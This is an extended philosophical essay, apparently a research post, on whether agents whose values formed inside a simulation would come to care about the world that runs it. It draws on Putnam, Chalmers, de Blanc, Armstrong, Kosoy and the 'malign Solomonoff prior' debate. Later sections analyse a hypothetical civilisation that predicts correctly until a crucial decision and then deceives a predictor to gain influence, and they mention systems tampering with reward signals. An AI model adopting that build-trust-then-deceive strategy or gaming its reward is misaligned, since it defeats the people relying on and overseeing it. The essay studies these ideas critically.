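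Critics object that Rowland offered no "equally good" option, but only one of the 73 said they would have chosen it. A more serious problem is that when everything else is equal, even a faint preference for reality determines which life people choose. Rowland's result shows which life people prefer but not how strongly, and the Boris experiment suggests that many of them would give up reality for a much more enjoyable life.

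### The people on the other side

Basil Smith, another philosopher who ran experiments on the machine, raised a different objection to De Brigard in 2011. Anyone who unplugs loses everyone they know, so people may stay mainly for their friends and families rather than for the virtual world itself.

Weijers later tested how much relationships affect people's choices in an ordinary plug-in scenario. He offered 140 Americans a permanent place in a machine that would serve only them, and 42% thought it best to accept. He told another 101 people that their families and friends had all entered machines of their own. Real contact with them would be impossible whether or not the participant accepted, but the machine would supply improved imitations. In this group, 68% thought it best to accept.

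Philosophers who study well-being want to know which life is better for the person who lives it, and these attachments get in the way. Weijers and Rowland therefore told respondents to ignore how anyone else would be affected. When a philosopher in another experiment answered "I cannot ignore my husband and son", the researchers counted the answer as a failure to accept the terms of the thought experiment. But the answer is evidence about how far people's values extend, because it shows that the respondent cares about two particular people and wouldn't accept an experience of them as a substitute.

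The results are therefore weaker evidence about how people would regard a host world than they first seem. A person could leave the machine out of curiosity, with no concern for anyone outside, or stay with their children and still wish the people outside well. De Brigard's outside world was also made of familiar things, such as Monaco and prisons. And as Smith complained, someone filling in a questionnaire isn't in the same state of mind as someone who has just learned that their whole life was a program.

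A better test would remove the choice of where to live, as sealing the valley's machine did. Suppose you must stay in the simulation, and nothing outside can ever affect you. You can press a button that gives you a week of mild headaches and gives a sick stranger in the host world the medicine they need. None of the surveys described here asked about a case like this. Someone who pressed the button would show terminal concern for the stranger, and the number of headaches they would accept would give some idea of how strong that concern is.

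### Who trained us?

Researchers in AI safety draw opposite lessons from the human case, partly because they disagree about which process corresponds to training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, treat evolution as the trainer. Selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but humans don't value the spread of their genes. Spreading genes corresponds to raising the stored count that decides who breeds in the valley. Biologists discovered our version of that count in the last two centuries, and hardly anyone wanted to raise theirs as a result. Most men aren't eager to donate to sperm banks, as they would be if they cared above all about spreading their genes.

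An agent can learn what its training selected for and still care about other things. Humans, however, did not evolve the goal of spreading their genes for a simple reason. Nobody in an ancestral band had a concept of genes, so selection had no such goal to favour over a taste for sugar or a love of children. An AI system that has read about its own training can have a concept of what it was selected for, and we can infer little from the human case about how that would affect its values.

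Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two other AI safety researchers, treat learning within a lifetime as the process that trains human values. In their view, evolution only supplied the brain's reward system, and each person then learned what to value from experience. This makes the results look more encouraging, because people come to value real things, including unfamiliar ones, when they might have ended up wanting only the feeling of reward. A woman who pays for her dog's operation, for example, wants the dog to recover.

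These two readings can both be right, because each uses a different side of Singh and colleagues' distinction between fitness and reward. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human values with fitness and find a mismatch. Turner and Pope compare them with reward and find that people care about more than the reward itself. They still disagree about which comparison is the better guide to AI, and human psychology alone can't settle that.

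Nozick's experience machine bears on Turner and Pope's reading. If learning had taught people to value only rewarding experiences, they should gladly accept life in the machine, and most of Nozick's original audience would have been wrong to refuse. The many refusals suggest that people value something outside their heads, and later experiments suggest that much of that is particular people they already know. This fits the view that lifetime learning attaches values to real things, but it gives much less reason to expect strong attachments to things a person has never encountered.

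Humans are also a small sample. On the evolutionary reading, all humans count as one result because they share a single history of selection. If another species had developed language and science, it might have been indifferent to strangers, or devoted to them. The lifetime reading includes many more learners, but they all have similar reward systems, and most grow up among people who teach them what to care about.

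That teaching makes it hard to say what counts as new. A child hears stories about foreigners, talking animals and visitors from space, and adults praise her for feeling sorry for them. If she later cares about a distant stranger, her concern may not have spread beyond her training environment, because on the lifetime reading that environment included the stories and the praise. To find out how far concern spreads without such teaching, we would need people who had never heard that strangers matter, and there may be no such people.

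Historians and philosophers have observed that moral boundaries widened over the last few centuries, too quickly for natural selection to explain much of the change. Some ambitions that began within a tribe grew to include the whole world, and a few people now say they care about other universes. People changed their minds partly because others persuaded them. An argument for kindness to animals typically starts from something the listener already cares about, such as a child's pain, then shows that a dog can feel pain too. This works only if the listener cares about pain in general, or can come to. Someone who cares about children because they are human can accept that dogs feel pain and still not care about it.

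Arguments can also narrow people's moral concern. A person who learned that her neighbours were crude imitations of people, without feelings, might reasonably stop worrying about them. Whether she would also stop caring about them depends on what she had cared about all along.

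## What happens to a value when the agent learns that its world is part of a larger one?

Suppose an adult in the simulated valley finds out that a computer runs the valley, and that the computer's owners have hungry children. The creature has to rethink what snow is and why there are winters. It may stop caring about the valley's young if it decides that simulated young don't matter. It may go on as before. Or it may want the owners' children fed too.

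Work in philosophy and AI bears on which of these to expect. Philosophers have asked what words refer to when their speaker has always lived in a simulation. AI researchers have tried to write rules for carrying a goal over from an old model of the world to a new one.

### What the creature's word for "young" refers to

Putnam, in *Brains in a vat*, imagines a planet whose people have never seen or imagined a tree. A passing spaceship accidentally drops a picture of one, and the people wonder whether it shows a building, a canopy or an animal. The picture represents a tree to us, but to them it represents only some strange object, as would a mental image exactly like one of ours. So a picture, thought or word can't be about trees through resemblance alone. It also needs some connection to them, like the one our word "tree" has because people see trees and climb them.

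Now take a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat while a computer supplied its experiences. It thinks "there's a tree" whenever it has the experience of seeing one. But it has never had any dealings with trees, so on Putnam's account its word "tree" doesn't refer to them. If the word refers to anything, it refers to something in the brain's experience or in the computer. (Putnam concludes that such a brain can't truly say "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "vat" doesn't refer to the thing it is floating in.)

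The same reasoning applies to the valley. The creatures learned their word for the young from the valley's young, so the word refers to them. A child in the host world isn't "young" in the creatures' sense, even if it looks just the same. If a creature values the good of whatever its word refers to, its value covers nothing outside the valley, even though the creature has never thought of the valley as having an edge.

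One detail of Putnam's argument fits the valley badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains that his brains came to be in their vats purely by chance, with no scientists or machines responsible. If someone had built the vat and copied the simulated trees from real ones, the brain's word "tree" would have an indirect connection to real trees. Programmers did build the valley, and if they modelled the creatures' young on their own children, the creatures' word may have referred to children in the host world all along. Putnam's principle requires a causal connection for reference but doesn't specify which connections are enough.

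### Young made of bits

Chalmers (2003) argues in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* that people who learn they have always lived in a simulation should keep most of their ordinary beliefs and change their minds about what things are made of. They would not be deluded in believing that there are trees around them, though many people's first reaction is that they would be. Suppose physicists discovered a level of bits beneath electrons, following the rules of some program. We would conclude that tables are made of bits, not that there are no tables. Suppose we also learned that someone outside space and time had created our universe. Many religious people already believe something similar without doubting that tables exist. Together these two discoveries amount to learning that we live in a simulation. Chalmers adds that it makes no difference how the computation is carried out, or whether anyone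 meant it as a simulation.

If Chalmers is right, the creature's young are real and so is their hunger, provided that a computation can have experiences. He takes no position on that condition in this paper. Everything the creature valued before still exists, so learning about the computer gives it no more reason to let its young starve than learning about atoms gave us to let ours starve.

It is harder to say whether the value covers the owners' children. Chalmers thinks that words like "hair" refer to a kind of stuff in the speaker's surroundings, so when someone raised in a simulation says "hair", the word refers to simulated hair, not to real hair outside the simulation. But he thinks "friend", "action" and "philosopher" mean the same in any surroundings, because we grasp directly what it takes to be one. He puts our basic concepts of minds and causes in this second group.

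He doesn't say whether "young" is more like "hair" or "friend", and for the creatures it could be either. Their word might mean an animal of the kind that bands like theirs bring up, whatever that kind turns out to be. Then it works like "hair" and doesn't cover a host-world child. Or it might mean someone small who feels hunger and can't yet find food. That definition uses only ideas about minds, causes and size, so the word works much more like "friend" and covers the host-world child. Creatures with either concept would feed the same animals in the valley.

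A person's history also affects what their words and concerns refer to. Chalmers describes a man who was hooked up to a simulation only yesterday and now believes he is in a casino in Las Vegas. His belief is false because he learned the name "Las Vegas" from the city outside the simulation. Suppose a mother who has always lived outside wakes up in such a simulation, and a girl who looks like her daughter asks for breakfast. The mother's concern is for her daughter at home, and if she learned the truth she would want to get out. A woman who had lived in the simulation since birth might have the same experience at breakfast, but her concern would be for the girl at the table, who is her daughter.

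In some simulations, the agent would discover that its value applies to fewer things than it thought. Chalmers describes programs that simulate only one person's surroundings and fill in the rest when that person travels. A creature in a valley simulated this way may have worried for years about cousins beyond the hills who don't exist. Once it knows, it will stop worrying about them, but its values needn't have changed, since it may simply have learned that there are fewer young than it believed.

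The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks that the inhabitants of any simulation are wrong about nearly everything around them. In his view, perception makes us directly aware of properties such as shape and distance, and nothing inside a computer has the shapes and distances that the inhabitants see. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, replies that we have already learned something similar about colour from science. An apple seems to have a simple, primitive redness on its skin, and physicists find no such thing there, yet apples are still red. Even if Horgan is right, the creature is wrong only in thinking that the young are huddled beside it. It can still be right that they are hungry, which is what its value is about, because hunger isn't a shape or a distance.

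### A thirsty visitor

These arguments are about what words refer to, and people don't always want exactly what their words refer to. Chalmers uses another of Putnam's thought experiments, Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its lakes hold a different chemical, XYZ, that seems just like water. Our word "water" refers to H₂O, so it doesn't refer to XYZ. Suppose XYZ also quenches thirst, and two people from Earth land beside a lake. One is thirsty, and is still glad to drink after someone tells her the formula. The other is a chemist who came to collect water for an experiment, and he doesn't take any. They use the word in the same way, but only her want extends to XYZ.

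A creature could likewise agree with Putnam that its word "young" doesn't refer to the owners' children and still want them fed. It could also have a word that does refer to them and not care about them, just as people talk every day about strangers they would give up nothing to help.

In any case, the creature can easily close the gap in reference. Once it knows about the computer, it can think of "the small hungry ones who depend on whoever built this". That description picks out the owners' children because it is built from general ideas about minds and causes. The creature can then think about those children, but we can't determine from any theory of how words refer whether it cares about them.

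### Carrying a goal from one model to another

AI researchers face a version of this problem when they write goals for machines. Many describe a goal as a *utility function*, which gives each possible state of the world a number for how good it is. To write one, the programmer needs a list of possible states, which depends on some picture of what the world contains. If the machine later adopts a better picture, the old list may no longer apply. An agent has an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new picture of the world in which the things its values were defined on are missing or changed.

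de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of a machine that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, where its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its picture at all. It needs some way to work out which quantum states count as a warm room.

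A programmer can avoid the problem by defining the machine's goal in terms of its sensations, which stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. If a valley creature values only the sight of fed young, no discovery about computers could leave it unsure what it wants. De Blanc rejects this solution because programmers want changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the machine may learn to tamper with the signal.

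His own method translates the goal. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states, in which at each step the agent takes one of a fixed set of actions and receives one of a fixed set of sensations.

1. Write each model as tables of probabilities. For each action, a table T gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the chance of each sensation in each state. Call the old model's tables T₀ and A₀, and the new model's T₁ and A₁.
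2. Choose a map φ from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, so that one new state corresponds to an old state with probability 0.7 and to another with 0.3. Choose a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes from old states to new ones. It needn't exactly undo φ.
3. Test the maps by prediction. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should match the new model's own prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁. In the other direction, φT₁φ⁻¹ should be close to T₀. The two models should also agree about sensations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.
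4. Add up all the mismatches, using a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and look for the pair of maps with the smallest total.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

De Blanc tests this on a corridor that an agent believes has four places. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program found the map below. The last column applies the same map to another goal, standing in the third of the four places.

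| Place in the new corridor | Old place it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants the right end, as most of us would expect. The agent that wanted the third place now wants the fourth, and values the middle place about half as much.

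De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the states at the ends, and the second of the four old states comes back as itself with probability 0.851. But the new model's middle state comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, and each of its neighbours is a more likely result, because the old model has no middle state.

The program starts at a random point and makes small improvements until no small change helps, so it can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. It found several different solutions this way, and the map in the table is the best from ten runs. An agent that stopped at a worse one could have ended up with a different goal. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation with large models. The method also doesn't cover an agent that gains a new sense or a new way to act, as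 a creature would if someone cut a window from the valley into the host world.

### A lamp in another building

We can extend the corridor example to something like a host world. The corridor still has four places, but the agent instead learns that there is a lamp in another building. A coin toss at each step decides whether the lamp is on, and the agent can neither see nor affect the lamp. The new model has eight states, one for each combination of place and lamp setting.

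The map that ignores the lamp has a total mismatch of zero. The old model predicts the agent's position perfectly. When φ⁻¹ translates that prediction back, it can add a 50% chance that the lamp is on, which matches the new model's prediction. No map that takes account of the lamp does as well. So whatever the agent wanted before, its translated goal gives no weight to whether the lamp is on. If the coin toss instead decided whether a child in the other building went hungry, the translated goal would give no weight to that either.

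This is because the method matches states only by what the agent senses and what its actions do, so the hungry child's resemblance to the young the agent already cares about makes no difference. A creature that used this method would care only about its own valley, even if it had always valued any young anywhere. That may be acceptable in a tool for translating goals between similar models, which is how de Blanc tests it, but the method can't determine whether a value extends to the host world.

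De Blanc suggests restating the problem by giving the agent one model of everything, with utilities for only some of the states, and asking it to extend them to the rest. This removes the need to translate, but like Krakovna and Kramar's agents, the agent could still assign any utilities to the states that training never reached.

### One concept, several heirs

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, treats an ontological crisis as an extreme case of *model splintering*. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses that term for any case in which the features someone used to define a goal break down. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the old concept to the new situation. This is easy when somebody paints a car a new colour, because it is obviously still a car. It is hard when an agent finds out that it was wrong about what the world is made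 of.

An old concept can have one sensible successor or several. Physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. People once had a single idea of hot and cold, which now has at least two successors. One is the physicist's temperature, which relates energy to entropy, and the other is the feeling of warmth, which neuroscientists study. Neither is the only correct successor, so someone who had promised to keep a guest "warm" would have to decide which she had meant.

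In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI system gets a reward for pictures labelled "happy". In its training pictures, the people with that label are always smiling. The system then learns to edit the text, so it can produce a sad face labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the system to notice that the label no longer always appears with a smile, and to generate several candidates for what its reward was about instead of continuing with whichever feature its programmers happened to use.

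The number of candidate features depends on what the agent has seen. Suppose a program learns to distinguish pictures of two zeros, one above the other, from pictures of two ones. It could use the top digit, the bottom digit, or any curve of either digit, so there are hundreds of candidates, though a human sees only two. If the program then sees a zero above a one, it has a reason to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features. Digits whose left and right halves don't match give it a reason to divide the pictures differently. Even without labels, these new pictures show which features can occur without each other, though they don't show which feature matters.

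A window into the host world would do the same for a valley creature. Once the creature saw hungry children without the valley's scent, it would know that "young" and "young with our scent" are different things, but it would not know which of the two it had cared about.

Armstrong compares models much as de Blanc does, by translating the probabilities of one into the terms of the other. For example, the laws that relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a simple gas follow from a model of one type of atom bouncing around, so moving to that model is a pure refinement. If the model has several types of atom, the old laws may turn out to be slightly wrong. Armstrong says it is easy to construct toy examples in which extrapolating a value to a new model works, and others in which there are too many options and a mistake would be too serious. He thinks experiments are needed to find out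 how hard it is to extrapolate human values.

He is more hopeful about one kind of mistake. If an AI system learns from videos of happy people, the explanation that always fits its training best is that the videos themselves matter. But he thinks a system with a good model of the world would rank "real people being happy" close behind, and certainly well ahead of stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he believes this strongly but has not proved it. If he is right, we should expect values to attach to real things fairly easily, but we still won't know how many real things they will cover.

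### A value defined for every universe

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, tried to design a goal that would never need translating, using utility functions that an agent could apply to any possible universe. She described this attempt in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, which she wrote under the name Squark.

Kosoy's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A simple rule determines each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. Some small patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and the agent wants there to be many of them, wherever they are. To score the possibilities, it considers every possible computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program produces a string of bits, which a fixed code, f, turns into a history of a grid. The agent looks for regions of that history that follow the game's rule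 and counts the gliders there.

This goal covers both simulated worlds and the worlds that host them. Suppose that someone in our universe runs the Game of Life on a laptop. A program that computes our universe and then reads the game's cells off the laptop produces a history with gliders in it, so the laptop's gliders count. An agent that lived on that laptop and had this goal would also care about gliders on other computers in our world. Learning that it lived on a laptop wouldn't cause an ontological crisis, because its goal already gave a score to every possible world. It would only learn more about which gliders its actions could affect. A follow-up, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (Squark, 2015), similarly treats the discovery of a theory of physics as something that lets the agent use an approximation when it makes decisions.

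The difficulty is recognising a glider. In the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a reader objects that universes don't come with grids drawn on them. If f has to find a laptop among the particles of our universe and read its memory correctly, then defining f is most of the work. The reader adds that f could be designed so that gliders appear only when the universe has some silly property, in which case the agent would care only about that property.

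Kosoy replies that the choice of f can change the agent's valuations by a factor of at most roughly 2ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that converts one code into another. She compares this to the choice of code in a length-weighted prior, whose effect evidence eventually outweighs.

But the reader answers that the agent gets no such evidence about utilities, so nothing it sees will ever correct an odd code for gliders. Even a 100-bit conversion program allows a factor of about 10³⁰, and in the valley a ten-bit change was enough to reverse the odds.

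The reader also suggests a more practical test for gliders. We could give the agent's prediction program a ready-made Game of Life simulator and see where in the universe using it makes prediction easier. But the program could write its own slightly different simulator instead, and the reader admits that the ways of discouraging this have serious flaws. These problems arise even though gliders have an exact definition, which nobody has for "young" or "hungry".

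Another dispute is about how much each part of a universe should count. In Kosoy's scheme, a part counts for less if picking it out takes a longer program. She thinks some such penalty is necessary, since otherwise minds that form by chance across vast stretches of space and time would dominate the total. A critic questions this particular penalty because it would make an agent care much more about a moment a round number of seconds after the beginning than about other moments of about the same age. The critic suspects that simplicity limits how much a finite being can care about distant things but doesn't determine how much it should.

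### The summoned helper

Kosoy and Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, later discussed a case in which one motive splits into several. Their exchange is in the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay about a mathematical rule that favours hypotheses with short programs.

Kosoy tells a story about someone who wakes with no memories in a chalk circle. A wizard explains that he and six others have summoned the newcomer to repair a hole in the fabric of the cosmos. The newcomer has a great desire to help whoever summoned it, presumably because of the spell, and starts on the repair. Being very intelligent, it also wonders why it is this particular person and not a milkmaid. It works out which civilisations are likely to exist across all simple universes and what they would want to simulate. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation centred on itself and that the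 simulators are its real summoners, so it decides to do what they want.

Byrnes doubts that a human-like mind would behave this way. He says people build a picture of the world from what they observe, and match the examples they receive of good things to do to parts of that picture. The helper in the story would therefore want to help El'Azar, to help "my summoner", and to fix the cosmos. Normally a single act serves all three motives. If the helper came to believe that El'Azar wasn't its summoner, a single act might no longer serve all three (Byrnes cites model splintering), and the helper would feel torn. He expects that the concrete and vivid motive would usually win. He says that he himself would go on helping El'Azar, and that no argument about simulators could get him to stab his family.

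Kosoy asks Byrnes to suppose he is highly confident that the simulators will send his whole family to hell unless he stabs them, and that if he does, they will come back to life and go to heaven. Kosoy grants that stabbing them would still feel wrong, but notes that surgeons cut people open for their own good. Byrnes, who says he is thinking out loud, replies that he can't imagine being more than 95% sure of any argument of this type. He thinks that people who do terrible things for religious reasons usually have more direct motives, such as hearing a voice or wanting to fit in. Kosoy answers that Byrnes is unconvinced only because nobody has worked the theory out, and that he might well believe it if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain.

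They are partly talking about different things. The man in the heaven-and-hell example still wants his family to be all right. He has a new belief about how to bring that about, and he cares about the simulators' wishes only as a means to it. If he learned that they could neither reward nor punish anyone, he would put the knife down. The helper in the original story would carry on, because it wants to help its summoner for the summoner's own sake and now believes that the simulators are its summoner. Its value hasn't changed, but the object of that value turns out to be in the host world. Neither has acquired a new value, whereas someone who learned about the simulators and grew fond of them would have.

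A small calculation shows how belief and value each affect the helper's choice. Suppose the helper gives a weight of 6 to El'Azar's good and 3 to its summoner's, and believes with probability p that the simulators summoned it. It considers a plan that helps the simulators and harms El'Azar. The harm to El'Azar counts as −6. The plan also scores +3 if the simulators are the summoner and −3 if El'Azar is. The expected total is 6p − 9, which is negative even when p is 1, so no amount of evidence that the simulators summoned it would persuade this helper to carry out the plan. A helper that gave El'Azar's good a weight of only 1 would get 6p − 4, and would betray him once p rose above two-thirds.

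Byrnes's prediction is about the weights, and Kosoy's story depends on a helper for whom "my summoner" has nearly all of the weight. But in her heaven-and-hell reply, obeying the simulators is what saves El'Azar, so the plan no longer harms him, and both helpers would follow it if they were sure enough. Kosoy is therefore right that a strong enough belief about simulators could change what almost anyone does, but this doesn't show that anyone would come to care about the simulators.

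Byrnes expects a large weight on El'Azar because he thinks rewards attach most strongly to whatever is in front of a person at the time, and only weakly to abstract ideas many steps away. El'Azar would have had to work hard to attach the helper's motives to the idea of "my summoner", and Byrnes sees no reason why he would. Byrnes bases this mostly on his own sense of how people's motives work. For thousands of generations, creatures in the valley have fed young that they could see and smell, so on his account their concern should have attached much more to the sight and smell of hungry young than to any general description. Such a creature would probably do more for one child it saw crying through a window than for a billion it knew of only from an argument.

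## Would the inhabitants of a simulation care about the world that runs it?

Kosoy told the story of the summoned helper while commenting on an argument that an ideal predictor would come under the influence of civilisations that exist only inside the programs it considers. The argument works only if those civilisations care about worlds other than their own. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the argument in a 2016 blog post, and Mark Xu later set it out at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. People still disagree about whether the argument is coherent, and in a later post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a critic complains that it has never made sense.

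### Predicting with every possible program

Suppose you have seen the digits 0101 and want to predict the next one. You could consider every computer program that might have printed them, give more weight to the shorter programs, and see what each prints next. Ray Solomonoff proposed this method in the 1960s. The *Solomonoff prior* gives a string of digits x the probability

P(x) = Σ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾,

where the sum runs over all programs p that print x, and L(p) is the length of p in bits. This is the length-weighted prior from the valley calculation, with programs in place of values. A program of 10 bits adds 1/1,024 to the probability of whatever it prints, and a program of 20 bits adds about a millionth. To predict the next digit, you compare P(01010) with P(01011). If the first is three times the second, the next digit is 0 with probability 75%.

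*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a more general definition that also covers processes involving chance. It numbers all the rules in a broad class of probability rules that computers can approximate, and gives rule i the weight 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁱ⁾, where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints i. If a computable process generates the digits, the predictions become accurate after enough observations.

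Nobody can use the method as it stands. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that no computer can calculate the prior, and that the prior depends on which universal computer we use to measure the programs, much as the odds in the valley depended on the creatures' concepts. Xu accepts that the argument may therefore have no practical effect, but Christiano thinks something similar could happen in neural networks. The argument has still led people to describe in some detail what they think a simulated civilisation would want.

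### A civilisation in sixteen bytes

The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A program that runs a whole universe from its beginning can be shorter than one that simulates a single town, because the town's streets and people take many bits to describe. Xu imagines using the prior to predict what someone will type next. A program could do this by simulating the person's surroundings, the Earth, or our whole universe. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that universe has simple enough laws, the program that simulates it might be the shortest.

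Xu estimates how short such a program could be. The rules of the Game of Life take 6 bytes in the most compact language he considers. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life would evolve, and 2 bytes to say which cell of the grid to read as the output. The total is 16 bytes, though he gives a range of 10 to 1,000. He says he isn't an expert, and the 8-byte figure is a guess.

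The civilisation in this universe eventually discovers how simple its laws are. It realises that people elsewhere who use the Solomonoff prior will give its universe a lot of weight, and works out which places in its universe they would most naturally read as output. It also simulates other universes to find people who are about to base an important decision on the prior. It then fills the places those people will read with the digits they will observe, so the program that runs its universe predicts correctly and keeps its weight. When the decision comes, it writes whatever digits will lead to the result it wants. In Xu's example, the decision is which program to run next, and the civilisation gets its own members written into the other universe.

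Here, the host world is the one where someone is using the prior, because that person's calculation runs the civilisation's universe as one program among many. The civilisation also simulates the host world to find out what it needs to predict. Like the valley's creatures, it evolved in one place and has the chance to affect another.

One objection is that a civilisation that writes false digits would lose its weight in the prior, because with enough data the prior predicts as well as the best program. Christiano replies that the civilisation can write correct digits until it reaches a decision whose outcome nobody can check, where a single false prediction might be enough to serve its purposes.

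### "Would you not want to?"

This planning is pointless unless the civilisation wants something to happen in the host world. In the comments on Xu's essay, the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi asks why it would. He says that he has preferences too but doesn't really care about other universes. He wonders whether the idea is that the inhabitants could use our universe to influence their own, since ours runs theirs.

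Xu replies that he does care, and asks whether Shimi wouldn't want to fill another universe with people living happy, fulfilling lives if he could. Shimi grants that he may have no good reason to favour people in his own universe. But he says that someone who buys malaria nets for a distant country knows roughly what the nets will do, whereas influencing another universe through a prior is very indirect, and he would know little about that universe. He thinks even an altruist would put it low on their list of priorities. Xu agrees that it is low on his own list, but it is still there, and he expects beings who control most of their universe to get around to most of the things on theirs.

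Shimi suggests that the inhabitants want to protect or improve their own universe, while Xu suggests that they value happy lives for their own sake, wherever those lives are. Xu's essay also gives a third motive, gaining access to resources in other universes. A civilisation with any of these motives would study the host world closely, so we couldn't tell from its curiosity whether it cared about anyone there.

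The exchange is also weak evidence that if humans ever controlled their whole universe, some would care about other universes and some wouldn't. Xu and Shimi belong to the same species and seem to have thought about similar questions, yet only one of them cares.

If the motive is the altruism Xu describes, "malign" may also be the wrong word for the result. A civilisation that cared about happy lives everywhere might steer us towards decisions we'd be grateful for. Another commenter thinks influence from many civilisations could be useful, because anyone who wants the right values should want to know what others value. Xu replies that this could be an advantage if there are moral truths to discover. But an altruistic civilisation might still have a strange idea of happiness, or want us replaced by something happier.

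### A more important universe

Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, objects for a different reason. He accepts that a civilisation might want to affect the world that simulates it, but doubts that it could. Its members can't see what their universe's program prints. If they move a star, they can't tell whether that turns a 0 into a 1 or does nothing. If they assume someone is using their program to predict, they can work out only that its output must have been right so far.

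Christiano replied in 2021 with a story told from the inhabitants' point of view. A civilisation spreads through its universe and finds that an abstract computer with only 22 internal states would generate all its laws of physics. Its members regard computers of that type as a mere curiosity of computer science, so they begin to suspect that they exist in the imagination of someone thinking about the Solomonoff prior, who lives in a more important universe than theirs. They care a lot about their own world, but this possibility interests them too, and Christiano says they would have cared about it anyway. They devote a tiny part of their effort to it, including a billion billion years of research. They then write their message in as many ways as they can, for example by arranging clumps of matter the size of stars, but never find out whether any of it worked.

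It isn't obvious why the inhabitants of a simulation would find the host world more important than their own. A valley creature that cares only about the valley's young could agree that the host world is larger, older and more fundamental than the valley, and still not care what happens there. The host world's importance would move the inhabitants to act only if they already had a value that applied to it.

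Later in the exchange, Christiano imagines that the inhabitants care about something like human flourishing and can get more of it by influencing the person who uses the prior. This value is like that of the creature that values any young, anywhere. A civilisation with such a value has a reason to act as soon as it learns about the host world. Christiano assumes this kind of value but doesn't show that evolution would produce it.

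### Is one civilisation enough?

Xu says his claim is closer to "there exists" than to "for all". Even if most civilisations are uninterested or too complicated, it seems likely that at least one simple universe has inhabitants who want to influence ours.

The prior includes every universe that a program can run, so it probably includes a civilisation that cares about even the minor details of our world. But the prior gives almost no weight to a universe that takes a thousand extra bits to describe.

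Suppose that programs containing civilisations are on average 15 bits shorter than the direct explanation of what we observe, which describes our universe and our place in it. If all the civilisations tried to predict us, they would outweigh the direct explanation by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000 to 1. Now suppose that only one in a million of them, by weight, cares enough to try, and the others make no useful predictions. The remaining civilisations have about 0.03 times the weight of the direct explanation, which therefore outweighs them by roughly 30 to 1.

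These numbers are invented, but they show both the strength and the limit of Xu's reply. Even a motive found in one civilisation in a thousand adds only about 10 bits, which Christiano calls significant but no great problem. Cohen points out that 10 bits may be small compared with the length of a whole program but large compared with the difference between two rival programs. Xu himself says that the caring universe must be simple relative to other programs that predict equally well. So one civilisation is enough only if it is simple enough, which its existence alone doesn't establish.

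A civilisation also has to care enough to commit the resources. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth lists what the argument requires. The civilisation's universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly quickly, because it may take many bits to specify a very late time. The civilisation needs a great deal of computing power and may have to coordinate with others attempting the same thing. The people it wants to influence must be able to reason about it. Finally, the civilisation must care "very much" about influencing other mathematically possible universes.

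Wyeth used to reject the argument that the prior is malign, but now sees no obvious logical flaw in it. The true explanation needs bits to single out, among all the stars and dust clouds, a planet where someone is making predictions. A civilisation interested only in decision-makers will look for such planets anyway, so its program can leave out most of those bits. But Wyeth suspects that caring about the whole mathematical multiverse is a philosophical mistake. If he is right, a civilisation might lose its concern for other universes as it became wiser. He guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice.

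Wyeth also quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, who has written widely on decision theory. Dai imagines a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations of our world, each with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. He argues that each simulation would have about as much weight as the real world. Some civilisations will choose not to run simulations, but he thinks the number of simulations more than makes up for this, provided that advanced civilisations are fairly likely to end up wanting to run them.

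However, that number depends on how much they care. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation could run a trillion simulations if it used all its resources, and that using a smaller share would reduce the number proportionally. Suppose also that there is one such civilisation, whether it cares or not, for every real world like ours, and that all of them have equal weight.

| Share of civilisations that care | Share of resources they spend | Simulations run by each one that cares | Simulations per real world |
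|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Nothing, because they prefer to spend at home | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| 1 in a million | One millionth | 1 million | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | One billionth | 1,000 | One millionth |

In every row, some civilisations care about our world. Simulations greatly outnumber real worlds in only one of them.

### What a mild concern would buy

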